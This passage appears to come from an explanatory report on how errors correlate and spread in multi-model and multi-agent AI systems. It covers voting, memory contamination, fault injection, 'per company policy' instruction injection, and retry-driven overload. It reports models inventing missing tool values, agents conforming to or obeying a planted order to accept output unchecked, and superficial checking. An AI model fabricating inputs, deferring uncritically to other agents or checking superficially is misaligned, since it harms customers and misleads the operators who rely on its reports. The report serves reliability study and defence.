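| Versions in the vote | Share of the independent gain, three versions | Share of the independent gain, five versions |
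|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in the same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models matters most. Varying the prompt, which Meyerson and colleagues suggested to make voters' errors less alike, made very little difference here, even though one of the three prompt styles explicitly asked for unconventional solutions. It also matters which models are combined. The best-matched pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three versions and 69% with five, while one pair of weak models did worse with five versions than a single version did on average.

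However, a well-matched pair isn't necessarily reliable. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. Builders should therefore test the best single model before paying to have several models vote.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that test results can make failures look more varied than they are. For one problem about the layout of values on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring where the values were. Two such programs may look independent in a small test but fail together on a different input.

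These figures don't cover the largest models, which Nogueira and colleagues left out partly because of cost. The prediction of *F*₁*F*₂/*T* also assumes that all tests are equally hard. The researchers separated ordinary tests from edge cases to reduce this problem, but difficulty still varies within each group, so some of the missing gain may come from tests that are hard for any program.

### Similar models or hard questions?

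Researchers disagree about how much of the joint failure comes from similarities between models and how much from the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and do so more often when they share a developer or architecture or are similar in size. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models answering 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems were all wrong on 172 of them. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

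Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, seemed to find the opposite. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate and collected 2.5 million answers. They split the error in each answer into the model's average error on that question and a remainder that varied from answer to answer. The remainders were uncorrelated between models on the same team, so in this sense the answers were independent.

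But the average errors accounted for about 91% of the variance, and combining answers can't remove them. If two answers have correlation *ρ* across questions, *N* answers are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For a typical model, thirty answers were worth 1.1. Averaging thirty of them reduced the error by 1.7%, while answers that were also unbiased on each question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes thirty of them worth about 1.7. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish models of the same family from unrelated ones by how closely their errors matched.

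The example in which 2% of inputs are hard shows how both results can be right. Two versions fail independently on any particular hard input, but over all inputs they fail together fifty times as often as independence predicts. The same data will therefore show no correlation when the analysis holds the input fixed, and a great deal when it counts shared failures across all inputs.

To decide whether to pay for a second model, the retailer needs the total number of joint failures, whatever their source. When choosing between candidates, it should compare the correlations that remain after adjusting for question difficulty, because hard questions count against every candidate.

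Raw overlap is especially misleading when models differ in ability. If two models each fail at random on 80% of questions, the questions both fail will make up two-thirds of those that at least one fails. If they each fail at random on 10%, that share is only about 5%. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) used this kind of overlap to compare twelve models on commonsense questions, and found it highest among the weaker open models. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least like the others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models agree when both are wrong, and found more correlation among accurate models. The two measures can easily give different results, because good models fail on few questions, but many of those questions may have one very tempting wrong answer.

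In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to remove the effect of tempting wrong answers. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they calculated an expected agreement *E* from the pair's error rates and from how often two wrong answers to a question coincide, which they estimated using the other 36 models. If *A* is the pair's actual agreement, the excess is (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*), which is zero when the pair agrees as often as expected.

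To see what predicted the remaining excess, Tieman and Markou measured how much better two models' free-form responses compress together than separately, after allowing for how often each character appears. The excess averaged 0.167 for the pairs that were most alike by this measure and 0.086 for the least alike. Similarity of meaning predicted almost nothing on its own. This is the best evidence of the three that models share weaknesses that the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain. However, it is a correlation across existing models, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models by this measure makes a vote more reliable.

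Treating difficulty as a property of the question is also a problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that their results can't separate the nature of the questions from knowledge the models acquired from similar text, or from mistakes in the answer key. (They found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the questions, too few to explain most of the effect.) If every model has learned the same false statement from the same popular web page, the question will look hard, and adjusting for difficulty will hide the common cause. So a finding that the vendor predicts little doesn't show that different vendors' models are independent, because they may all have the same weakness.

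A difference in developer is weak evidence that two components will fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* estimated that a shared developer raised agreement between models by about 7 percentage points in one data set and 2 in another. Whether two components run the same model matters much more, both in the voting results of Nogueira and colleagues and in the estimates, where the correlation was 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models.

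### Different models, same evidence

Using different models doesn't help when the same page misleads all of them, like the retailer's outdated warranty page. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) simulated three reviewers who voted on risky changes to a computer system, with two votes enough for approval. When a fault corrupted the evidence that all three used, three copies of one model approved 97.3% of unsafe changes, and three different models approved 96.8%. Three copies of one model approved 6.7% when each had its own source of evidence and the fault corrupted only one source.

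This simulation used no language models. He and Yu programmed the reviewers to err with set probabilities when their evidence was bad. The comparison also left out faults common to a whole model family, and including them would make three copies of one model look worse. The results therefore illustrate the argument but don't test it. A real model might notice that a report was implausible, or might misread good evidence in the same way as its copies. He and Yu have published 120 tasks for testing how real models behave.

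One of these tasks is a proposal to delete a copy of a database. The monitoring service reports no activity, but three queries are running. The network's traffic records and the database's status report both show the queries. Three reviewers who consult only the monitoring service cannot learn of the queries, however different their models are. If each consults a different source, two of them have the evidence to stop the deletion.

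He and Yu measure the weakness of a panel of voting reviewers by the smallest number of faults that can affect enough reviewers to decide the vote. If three of five votes are enough and one outdated feed supplies three reviewers, the number is one. They prove that adding reviewers can't raise this number while the required number of votes stays the same. Giving reviewers separate evidence helps, as does requiring more votes when the evidence is already partly separate.

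The answer also depends on how far back someone traces the evidence. Two reviewers may use different programs that read the same database, so a single fault in the database can mislead both. In the washing machine case, the retailer might compare the warranty page with the end date in the order record, so that a wrong refusal would require two faults. But if the software that creates order records takes the warranty length from the same old page, one fault is enough.

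Besides evidence, reviewers can share model weights, training data, prompts, tools and the provider's infrastructure (He and Yu, 2026, *The Honest Quorum Problem*). Replacing the model changes the weights and perhaps some of the training data, but leaves the rest unchanged.

### Different companies, same infrastructure

The last item on that list can affect companies that have never dealt with each other. A November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen warns that buying from several AI providers may not protect businesses from simultaneous failures. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report found that apparently independent systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) adds that failures could therefore spread across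 whole industries.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, the rival chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all suffered outages. Walker (2026) reported them for Axios in *Widespread AI outage underway*, using data from the outage tracker Downdetector. Each chatbot fails fairly often, but simultaneous failure of all three is unusual. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, counted more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States alone. A business that used one of these services and kept another as a backup could have lost both.

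The overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok may not have been a common-cause failure. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the providers identified no common cause, so coincidence and a hidden shared dependency both remain possible. Conceivably, one service failed first and its users overloaded the others, which would make the outages a cascade.

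## How does one component's error spread to the others?

A failure can cascade when a component retries failed calls so often that it overloads its neighbours. An error can also spread when one component produces a wrong statement and the next takes it as input. The statement can then end up in places the first component never writes to, even if no component is slow or overloaded.

### From a wrong passage to a stored fact

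Suppose the retailer has deleted its outdated warranty page, and the customer asks about the washing machine again. This time the retriever returns a page about machines sold to launderettes, which carry a 12-month warranty. The page is irrelevant, but it shares many words with the question, so the reranker keeps it. The language model writes a clear, polite reply saying that the warranty ended two months ago and a repair costs £90. A memory component condenses the conversation into one line: "Customer's washing machine is out of warranty." A week later the customer asks for an engineer. The booking agent reads the note, doesn't look up the warranty terms because it already has an answer, and adds £90 to the order.

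Each handoff removed something that could have exposed the mistake. The page's title mentioned launderettes, but the reply left that out, and the note also left out the reasoning. The booking agent therefore has less chance of detecting the error than the reranker had, although its action is the one that costs the customer money. The note remains even if an engineer removes the launderette page from the index the next morning.

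The booking agent may also store its own note, such as "Customer accepted charge for out-of-warranty repair". Memory then holds two records that agree, so a component that looks for corroboration will find it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, in which a stored error affects later behaviour, from reproduction, in which that behaviour leads the system to store the error again in a new form. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) points out that reproduction can happen without an attacker. An agent only has to retrieve some records, answer from them and add the answer to the same store.

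The first error can also come from the model. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) report that when a request omits a value a tool needs, models tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking. If the model invents a purchase date, a program that calculates when the warranty ends will process it like any other date.

### Why monitoring misses the error

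The false note causes silent degradation because it is in the required format and every component still answers on time without reporting an error. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that wrong runs often finish without a hard error signal. The cause is also hard to find afterwards, because the language models that judged the failed runs sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong.

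Outputs can pass a format check more often while their content gets worse. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, took 60 cases derived from complaints to a US consumer finance agency and prepared four versions of the evidence for each: clean, compressed so that details disappeared, missing parts, and containing conflicting material. A pipeline running on the model GLM-5.2 then made a decision, audited it and escalated the case. At the decision stage, 51% of outputs had a valid format when the evidence was clean and 85% when it was compressed, but the share that Rahman counted as successful fell from 51% to zero.

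Both figures need caveats. Only about half the outputs were readable initially, which left plenty of room for improvement. A successful output also had to include the model's own positive judgement of validity, so a model that rightly called the evidence inadequate could have been counted as failing. The experiment used one model in a single run. Still, it shows that the rate of valid output can rise even as the evidence gets worse.

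Memory filters have a similar weakness. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of a stored record that Alice graduated in 2015, when the year given in the conversation was 2012. The false record is just as relevant, novel and recent as the true one would be, so a filter that ranks records by those qualities can't detect the error. A better retriever only finds the false record more reliably. *ConsistencyGate* proposes comparing each record with its source before storing it.

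*MemDoctor* (2026) traced such errors from memory to answer by planting mistakes in an agent's memory and comparing the results with those of a harmless edit. Distorted records raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still in memory. When the model had to diagnose its own failure without being told that the answer was wrong, it found no problem in two-thirds of the distortion cases. When it was told, it mostly blamed the answering step, because the record appeared to support the answer.

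### Which arrangements let errors through?

In two reports for the Australian government, the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute examined the conditions under which errors spread. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe cascading reliability failures, in which a network of agents passes on and reinforces one agent's erratic results. They also list two problems that make this worse: similar models share weaknesses, and agents tend to conform to one another's errors instead of judging independently. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, add that errors surface quickly in software, where a program can test the output, but long-range planning has no comparable test, so an early error compounds over every later step.

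The retailer's assistant has several of these weaknesses. The booking agent accepts the note without checking it, many components read the same memory, everything depends on what the retriever finds first, and one model both writes the replies and reviews them.

Researchers can measure the effect of such weaknesses by injecting faults, or introducing them on purpose. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems, each running on GPT-5 and then on DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes programs through a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and its judge agent sends faulty answers back for revision. Camel pairs two agents that shop on a simulated website. The researchers rewrote prompts, altered messages between agents or changed where messages went. They then took the tasks each system could normally solve and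 counted how many it still solved with the fault present.

| Injected fault | MetaGPT (fixed sequence) | Table-Critic (revision loop) |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Conflicting roles for one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Vague or contradictory user instructions | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| An order to accept other agents' output unchecked | as low as 0% | 6–71% |

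Errors that caused a visible failure did little damage. A badly formed tool call produced an error message, the agent tried again, and over 90% of tasks still succeeded. Duplicated and misdirected messages did even less harm in MetaGPT, because ordinary code filters them out. False content in the correct format was much more harmful. When researchers inserted false statements into MetaGPT's work, it solved 45% of tasks with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 did better because it compared what it received with the original task.

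It could do this because MetaGPT keeps all messages in a shared pool. When information went missing, a later agent could also look it up there. MetaGPT kept over 90% of its successes under that fault, while Camel, which has no such pool, kept about 67%. So a shared memory can repair errors as well as spread them, depending on what it holds. If the retailer stored the retrieved page and the customer's own words beside the note, the booking agent could check the note against them.

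When told to accept output without checking it, Table-Critic kept 6% of its successes with GPT-5 and 71% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones. MetaGPT's fall to zero is harder to explain by the spread of errors alone. Without faults it solved 89% or 99% of its tasks, depending on the model, so there were normally few upstream errors to accept. The changed prompt may have disrupted the work in other ways.

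The three systems also did different jobs, so the comparison can't fully separate the benefit of a revision loop from the difficulty of the task. But *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* also suggests that revision helps. With faulty agents, performance fell by 5.5% in a structure where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. An inspector added to review and correct messages fixed up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

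### Does a bad first step decide the outcome?

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested how an early mistake affects the later stages of a pipeline. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked from it, and a critic gave the final answer. Barrak tested eight combinations of three models in these roles on 673 questions about programming, logic and general exam subjects. Because every stage gave an answer, Barrak could see where each mistake began and whether a later stage repaired it.

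As the planner, GPT-4o gave a wrong first answer to 40% of the exam questions, compared with 7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure in the pipeline.

The same data show that later stages can undo much of this damage. GPT-4o was the planner in two pipelines and gave 213 wrong first answers to the exam questions. The two pipelines gave only about 84 wrong final answers, so the later stages must have corrected at least 129. Most of the remaining errors came from the pipeline that also used GPT-4o as executor and critic, which got 77% of the questions right. The other pipeline, with Claude Sonnet as executor and Gemini as critic, got 91% right.

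This is partly an argument against using one model as both author and checker. But Gemini alone answered 92% of the exam questions correctly, slightly more than the pipeline it was checking. As the critic, it received the original question along with the earlier answers, so it may simply have solved the question again. Either way, a capable component with access to the original input stopped the error. The retailer's booking agent may run on an equally capable model, but it receives only the note.

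Errors are unusually easy to trace in multiple-choice questions, where a critic can correct a wrong answer by choosing another option. A bad plan for a large program may shape hundreds of later decisions, which a critic can't replace with a single change.

### How far can one error travel?

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a single false claim much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. In the next round it is

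*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *βs*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product runs over the agents *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first term covers an agent that already relied on the claim and has not dropped it, which happens with probability *δ* per round. The second covers an agent that did not rely on it but picks it up from at least one of the others. Each agent that relies on the claim passes it to a given reader with probability *β*.

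While few agents rely on the claim, it spreads if *βρ* > *δ*, where *ρ* is the spectral radius of the network of messages (the size of its largest eigenvalue). If every agent reads *d* others, *ρ* equals *d*. Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025 for agents that all talk to one another. With four such agents, each reads three others, so *βρ* is 1.11, more than forty times *δ*, and the expected number of agents relying on the claim roughly doubles in the first round.

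The condition is less useful for a pipeline in which messages only move forward. There *ρ* is zero, so the formula predicts no growth, but an error at the start can still pass from each component to the next. With a *β* of 0.92, the value fitted to a layered arrangement, an error would pass through five handoffs about 66% of the time.

To test the spread in practice, the researchers planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, across six popular frameworks for building agent teams. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, including those assigned to review the work. The spread also depended on where the error started. In LangGraph, where a supervisor directs several workers, an error planted in the supervisor reached all the agents, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7%. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. Later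 corrections also had more to undo. On average, one round of contaminated work preceded a correction at step 2, and 3.9 rounds preceded one at step 6.

The error in these results had an advantage in spreading because the notice was plausible and arrived as an instruction, and the other agents may have had nothing to compare it with. When the researchers instead put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result. When they added wording such as "per company policy", it did so in at least 85% of runs in most settings. They meant this as a model of an attack, but an honest mistake can carry the same authority. For example, the retailer's launderette page is a genuine company policy, but it applies to different customers.

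### Checks that pass errors on

Records of ordinary runs show what goes wrong when no one has planted an error. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1,600 traces, or step-by-step records of runs, from seven frameworks, and identified 14 types of failure from a close analysis of 150 traces. According to *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026), about 44% of the failures are problems of system design, such as repeating steps or not recognising when to stop. Another 32% are misalignment between agents, and 24% are stopping too early or missing, incomplete or incorrect checking.

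The taxonomy records where an agent misbehaved, not how an error moved, so none of its 14 failure types is "accepted a false statement from another component". An error that spread would mostly be recorded as a failure of checking. Frameworks with explicit checkers had fewer failures, but the checks were often superficial. Adding a check of the overall goal raised success by 15.6%. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o, so their failure rates of 41% to 87% are weak evidence about current agents.

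*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Repeated steps, the most common type in the original data, occurred in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so they barely distinguish the two groups. Some of the gap for checking follows from the definition, because a run that checks a wrong answer and then submits it counts as having checked incorrectly. Still, the results suggest that operators should worry more about incorrect checking than about repeated steps.

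*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. The pipeline produced a confident probability anyway. In another case, agents spread an error by criticising one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared.

### Detected but not repaired

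Better checks help when no component notices an error, but not when a component notices it and the system carries on anyway. Rahman measured detection and recovery separately in the pipeline. All 141 readable outputs from the audit stage on degraded evidence flagged the degradation, though six also gave some false assurance. The escalation stage followed, and none of its 112 readable outputs recovered the case. These scores also came from the model's own output, so they need the same caution as the earlier ones. Rahman suggests that recovery may require evidence or authority that the later stage doesn't have. If the retailer's auditor reports that a warranty note looks doubtful, a component that has only the same note can't correct it. Someone or something has to search again, ask the customer or stop the booking.

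Xie and colleagues found the same gap while building a defence, a layer that sits between the agents and splits each message into single claims. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed, and records where the claim came from and what it depends on. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. Depending on the setting, it passes uncertain claims on with a warning or checks them first.

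| Defence | Runs with an uncontaminated result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim tracing, cheapest setting | 89% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracing, strictest setting | 94% | 57,610 |

With no defence, only about 2% of runs avoided contamination. With the checks running but blocking switched off, 3% did, although those runs used about 35,000 tokens each. Two rival defences prevented contamination in more than three-quarters of runs, but mostly by interrupting the work, and only 11% and 16% of their runs produced a usable, clean result.

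The layer's success depends on whether the claims it treats as confirmed are true. The researchers built its knowledge base and planted the falsehoods themselves. A similar layer at the retailer might check the washing machine note against the document index, find the launderette page and treat the error as confirmed.

### What planted faults leave out

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Experimenters can make these faults repeatable by injecting them, but they then decide where and how often the faults occur. MetaGPT's score under a planted falsehood therefore doesn't show how often it would fail in use. To estimate that, operators need records from live systems, such as a recent corpus of 150 production incidents. A modest sample can be useful. *Understanding Communication Failures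 in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types, and 50 runs were enough to find all the broad categories. Some of the types most relevant to how errors spread, including misread evidence and undue agreement, were so rare that they took far more runs to find.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Jia and colleagues used a separate model, GPT-5-mini, to write theirs. A checker that runs on the retailer's own model may miss more of that model's own mistakes, as Ghanem expects, so the experiments could understate the danger. They could overstate it where the planted claim contradicts nothing the agents can see, because many ordinary mistakes conflict with an order record or a test result, which can expose them.

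Most of these tests end within minutes, whereas the retailer's note may stay in memory for months. It can also become false in that time if the retailer extends the warranty on machines it has already sold. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* cites a test in which even the best models noticed only about 55% of memories that later events had made invalid. The experiments also have no customers. A customer who knows that the warranty lasts two years will object to the £90 charge and may get the note corrected. Another may just pay, and the retailer's records will then show a completed repair and no complaint.

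## How can overhead starve the core?

A system's overhead is the capacity it uses for coordination, checking and record-keeping instead of the task. The checks that stop errors from spreading run on the same machines as the task. For example, the strictest claim-tracing defence that Xie and colleagues tested used about four and a half times as many tokens per usable result as simple self-review. Some overhead is worthwhile, but in some conditions it can use up nearly all the capacity needed to answer customers.

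### What an assembly spends apart from the task

Much of the overhead is repetition, because every call in an agent's session has to include the conversation so far. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines 7,108 calls that coding agents made during command-line tasks. The median prompt was 25,600 tokens long and the median reply only 160. About 98% of the prompt tokens had already appeared in the previous call.

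The total number of prompt tokens sent in a session grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) tested model servers with 25-turn sessions whose prompts start at 6,000 tokens and grow by 1,300 each turn. Each session sends about 540,000 prompt tokens, although its longest prompt has only about 37,000.

Tool descriptions are part of the repeated text. If the retailer describes 20 tools in 300 tokens each, every call includes 6,000 tokens of descriptions, even when the question needs only the order lookup. Loading descriptions only when needed, as OpenAI's harness does, avoids some of this overhead.

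Agents in a team also read one another's output. If each of five agents writes 1,000 tokens and all of them read everything, the team reads 25,000 tokens per round, and a team of ten reads 100,000. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (Dubey, 2026) reports that five-agent pipelines for reviewing code used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, and that 29% to 38% of these were context for agents that did nothing with it. The paper gives no data behind these figures, so they are only a rough indication. But its method, which activates agents in turn and gives the idle ones a short summary, cut token use by 27% on average and lowered performance by at most about two percentage points, which suggests that much of the context was unnecessary.

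Safety checks add further calls. The washing machine question needed four calls to the retailer's language model: one to route it, one to rank the passages and two to compose the reply. Checking the customer's message and the finished reply with the same model would bring the total to six. A small classifier trained for the purpose would use less computation per check, but it would need its own memory and processor time.

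Logging and message handling can take very little time in normal operation. In Zhang and Wang's *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), detailed logging took at most 0.7% of a model server's running time, and a proxy that relayed every call added three milliseconds to the average wait for the first token. Retries also add no work while every call succeeds, but during an overload in the same experiments, they made up three-quarters of the work that the server accepted.

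### The outage of 11 December 2024

A monitoring program can use few resources on the machine it runs on and still put a heavy load on the core. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains how a new monitoring service disrupted ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the company's developer interface for more than four hours on 11 December 2024.

OpenAI runs its models on clusters of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers the machines, and a data plane, which does the work for customers. To improve reliability, engineers installed a service that collected detailed measurements of the control plane. The service was configured so that every machine sent requests to the control plane, and each request took more work to answer in a larger cluster. The total load therefore grew with the square of the cluster's size. A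 test cluster a tenth as large would have had only a hundredth of the load, and the test before the rollout found no problem. Engineers had also checked how much processor time and memory the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

The data plane was supposed to keep working without the control plane, but its components needed the control plane to look up one another's addresses. Each machine kept a temporary copy of the addresses, which hid the problem for up to 20 minutes while the rollout continued. When the copies expired, the machines all had to look up the addresses again, which added to the overload.

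Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m., and by 3:16, when customers first noticed a problem, the engineers knew the cause. But to remove the service they had to use the control plane, which was too overloaded to accept their commands. They simultaneously shrank the clusters, blocked access to the administrative interface and gave the control plane more servers. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. Some clusters took longer because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time.

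The outage lasted so long because engineers needed the control plane to repair it. OpenAI said it would build emergency access to the control plane and make the data plane less dependent on it. The retailer could similarly reserve part of its rate limit for the engineers who switch components off.

### The Mars Pathfinder resets

A critical task can also starve on a computer with enough capacity for all its work, if less urgent tasks get the processor first. This happened to NASA's Mars Pathfinder, which landed on 4 July 1997. *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997) reports that the spacecraft's computer began to reset itself a few days later. Jones's source was a talk by David Wilner, whose company made the computer's operating system.

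The computer ran many tasks on one processor, always running the most urgent task that was ready. A high-priority task moved data between parts of the spacecraft, and a low-priority task collected weather measurements. Both sometimes needed the same lock, a marker that only one task can hold at a time. If the weather task held the lock, the data task had to wait, normally for a very short time. Occasionally, medium-priority tasks became ready during this wait and took the processor from the weather task. The weather task then couldn't release the lock, so the most urgent task had to wait for less urgent ones, a problem called priority inversion. When a safety check found that the data task had not finished on time, it restarted the whole computer.

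Reeves, who was responsible for the flight software, found the lock in an operating-system routine that waits for incoming data. The fix was priority inheritance, in which a task temporarily takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for a lock it holds. The weather task would then run ahead of the medium-priority tasks, finish its work and release the lock. The operating system already offered this option, and the resets stopped after engineers turned it on by sending a short program to Mars.

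The engineers had left priority inheritance off to save time. Jones recounts that they thought the data task ran too often and was too time-critical to bear the extra overhead. Avoiding this small overhead exposed the task to a much longer delay. The consequences were mild, however. *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Dr. Dobb's, 1999) reports that the resets lost no data already collected but postponed the rest of the day's work.

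One or two resets had occurred in testing before launch. Nobody could reproduce them, and Jones reports that the engineers attributed them to a hardware glitch. In *Priority Inversion* (Dr. Dobb's), Reeves explains that the fault appeared only when the weather task was collecting data and the medium-priority tasks were heavily loaded.

The retailer's assistant could have the same problem. Suppose a background component locks a customer's record while it asks the language model to summarise an old conversation. Its call waits behind a bulk job that is sorting thousands of product reviews. The customer then asks a question, which has top priority, but the assistant can't open the record to answer it. Giving the background call the same priority as the question would solve this. Some safety-critical computers instead give each component fixed time slots.

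### How retries multiply load

In both cases, service returned once engineers removed or corrected the cause, but retries can produce an overload that continues after its cause is gone.

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80. A short disturbance makes every request time out, and each client tries three more times. The server now receives 80 × 4 = 320 requests a second, more than three times its capacity, although customers are asking no more questions than before. If several layers of a system retry separately, their attempts multiply. With three layers that each make up to four attempts, one question can produce 64 requests.

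The overload lasts because the server spends its capacity on attempts that it finishes too late or never finishes, and clients then send the same requests again. High demand alone would not sustain it. Only 80 new requests arrive each second, so if the server gave 100 useful answers a second, the backlog would shrink.

Retries are especially harmful when they arrive together. In Pandey and Singh's *Failure Atlas* (2026), 100 agents received a brief error from a simulated model provider at the same moment, and all waited the same fixed time before retrying. Every wave of retries exceeded the provider's rate limit, and 25% of requests failed permanently. The usual remedy is exponential backoff with a random delay. Each client waits about twice as long after every failure, for instance one second, then two, then four, plus a random amount so that the clients retry at different times. This let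 the requests through in Pandey and Singh's reproduction. Pandey and Singh work for a company called Metriqual and simulated the provider, so the 25% is an illustration rather than an estimate for real services.

### An overload that outlasts its trigger

A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its trigger has ended. The trigger may be a burst of requests, a restart or a temporary loss of capacity. The overload continues because the system's response to being slow creates more work, which slows it further. To recover, the system must complete work faster than new work arrives while still running at its reduced speed, so a return to normal load may not be enough.

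In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulate a server that handles 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. Clients give up after nine seconds and retry up to three times. The load rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returns to 9.5, but the queue is still full 600 seconds later. At 10 requests a second, a queue of 90 takes nine seconds to clear, so beyond roughly that length most requests time out before the server reaches them. The researchers' analysis puts the turning point somewhat lower, at a queue of 65 to 75. Reducing arrivals to eight a second lets the queue empty quickly. Without retries, the queue would also drain at 9.5, because arrivals would be below capacity.

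No component in this example is defective. A client that retries a lost request is behaving sensibly, and a server that answers everything in its queue is working correctly. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) define a metastable fault as a cycle in which components that are each stable on their own destabilise one another. Testing the components separately therefore won't reveal the fault. In their simulation of a retry storm, exponential backoff removed the failure. They consider it even better for the server to answer first attempts before retries, because this avoids the extra delay of backoff.

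### A ten-minute surge on a server for agents

Lu and colleagues showed that a model server can become trapped like this even when clients never retry. They replayed recorded coding sessions on two graphics processors running the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with one processing prompts and the other generating replies. When a session returned with a longer prompt, the server could reuse the results in its prefix cache and process only the new tokens.

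With 3.3 new sessions a minute, the server used about a twelfth of its prompt-reading capacity and began each reply in about 0.2 seconds. The researchers then doubled the arrival rate for ten minutes. Sessions that arrived in the hour after the surge produced useful output at a rate of 17 an hour, compared with 138 in an otherwise identical run without the surge. The median wait for the first token reached about a minute. After a smaller surge of 33%, the server recovered within 20 minutes.

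The server was busy throughout, and after the large surge it still completed 80% as many calls as in the run without one. But Lu and colleagues counted a session only if its text arrived steadily and it took at most four times as long as it would on an idle server. After the surge, few sessions met both conditions.

A feedback loop through the cache keeps the server slow. The average number of active sessions equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average duration. At 3.3 arrivals a minute, about 43 sessions are active if each lasts 13 minutes, and about 86 if each lasts twice as long. Each active session needs cache space for its conversation, even while it waits for a tool. Once the conversations needed about twice the space available, the server found only about 30% of the prompt text in its cache, compared with 95% when healthy, and had to process the rest again. That slowed every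 call, which made the sessions last even longer.

This recomputation raised the number of prompt tokens the server had to read from 2,500 a second to between 28,000 and 35,000. The server could read about 31,000 a second, so it used nearly all of that capacity to reread text.

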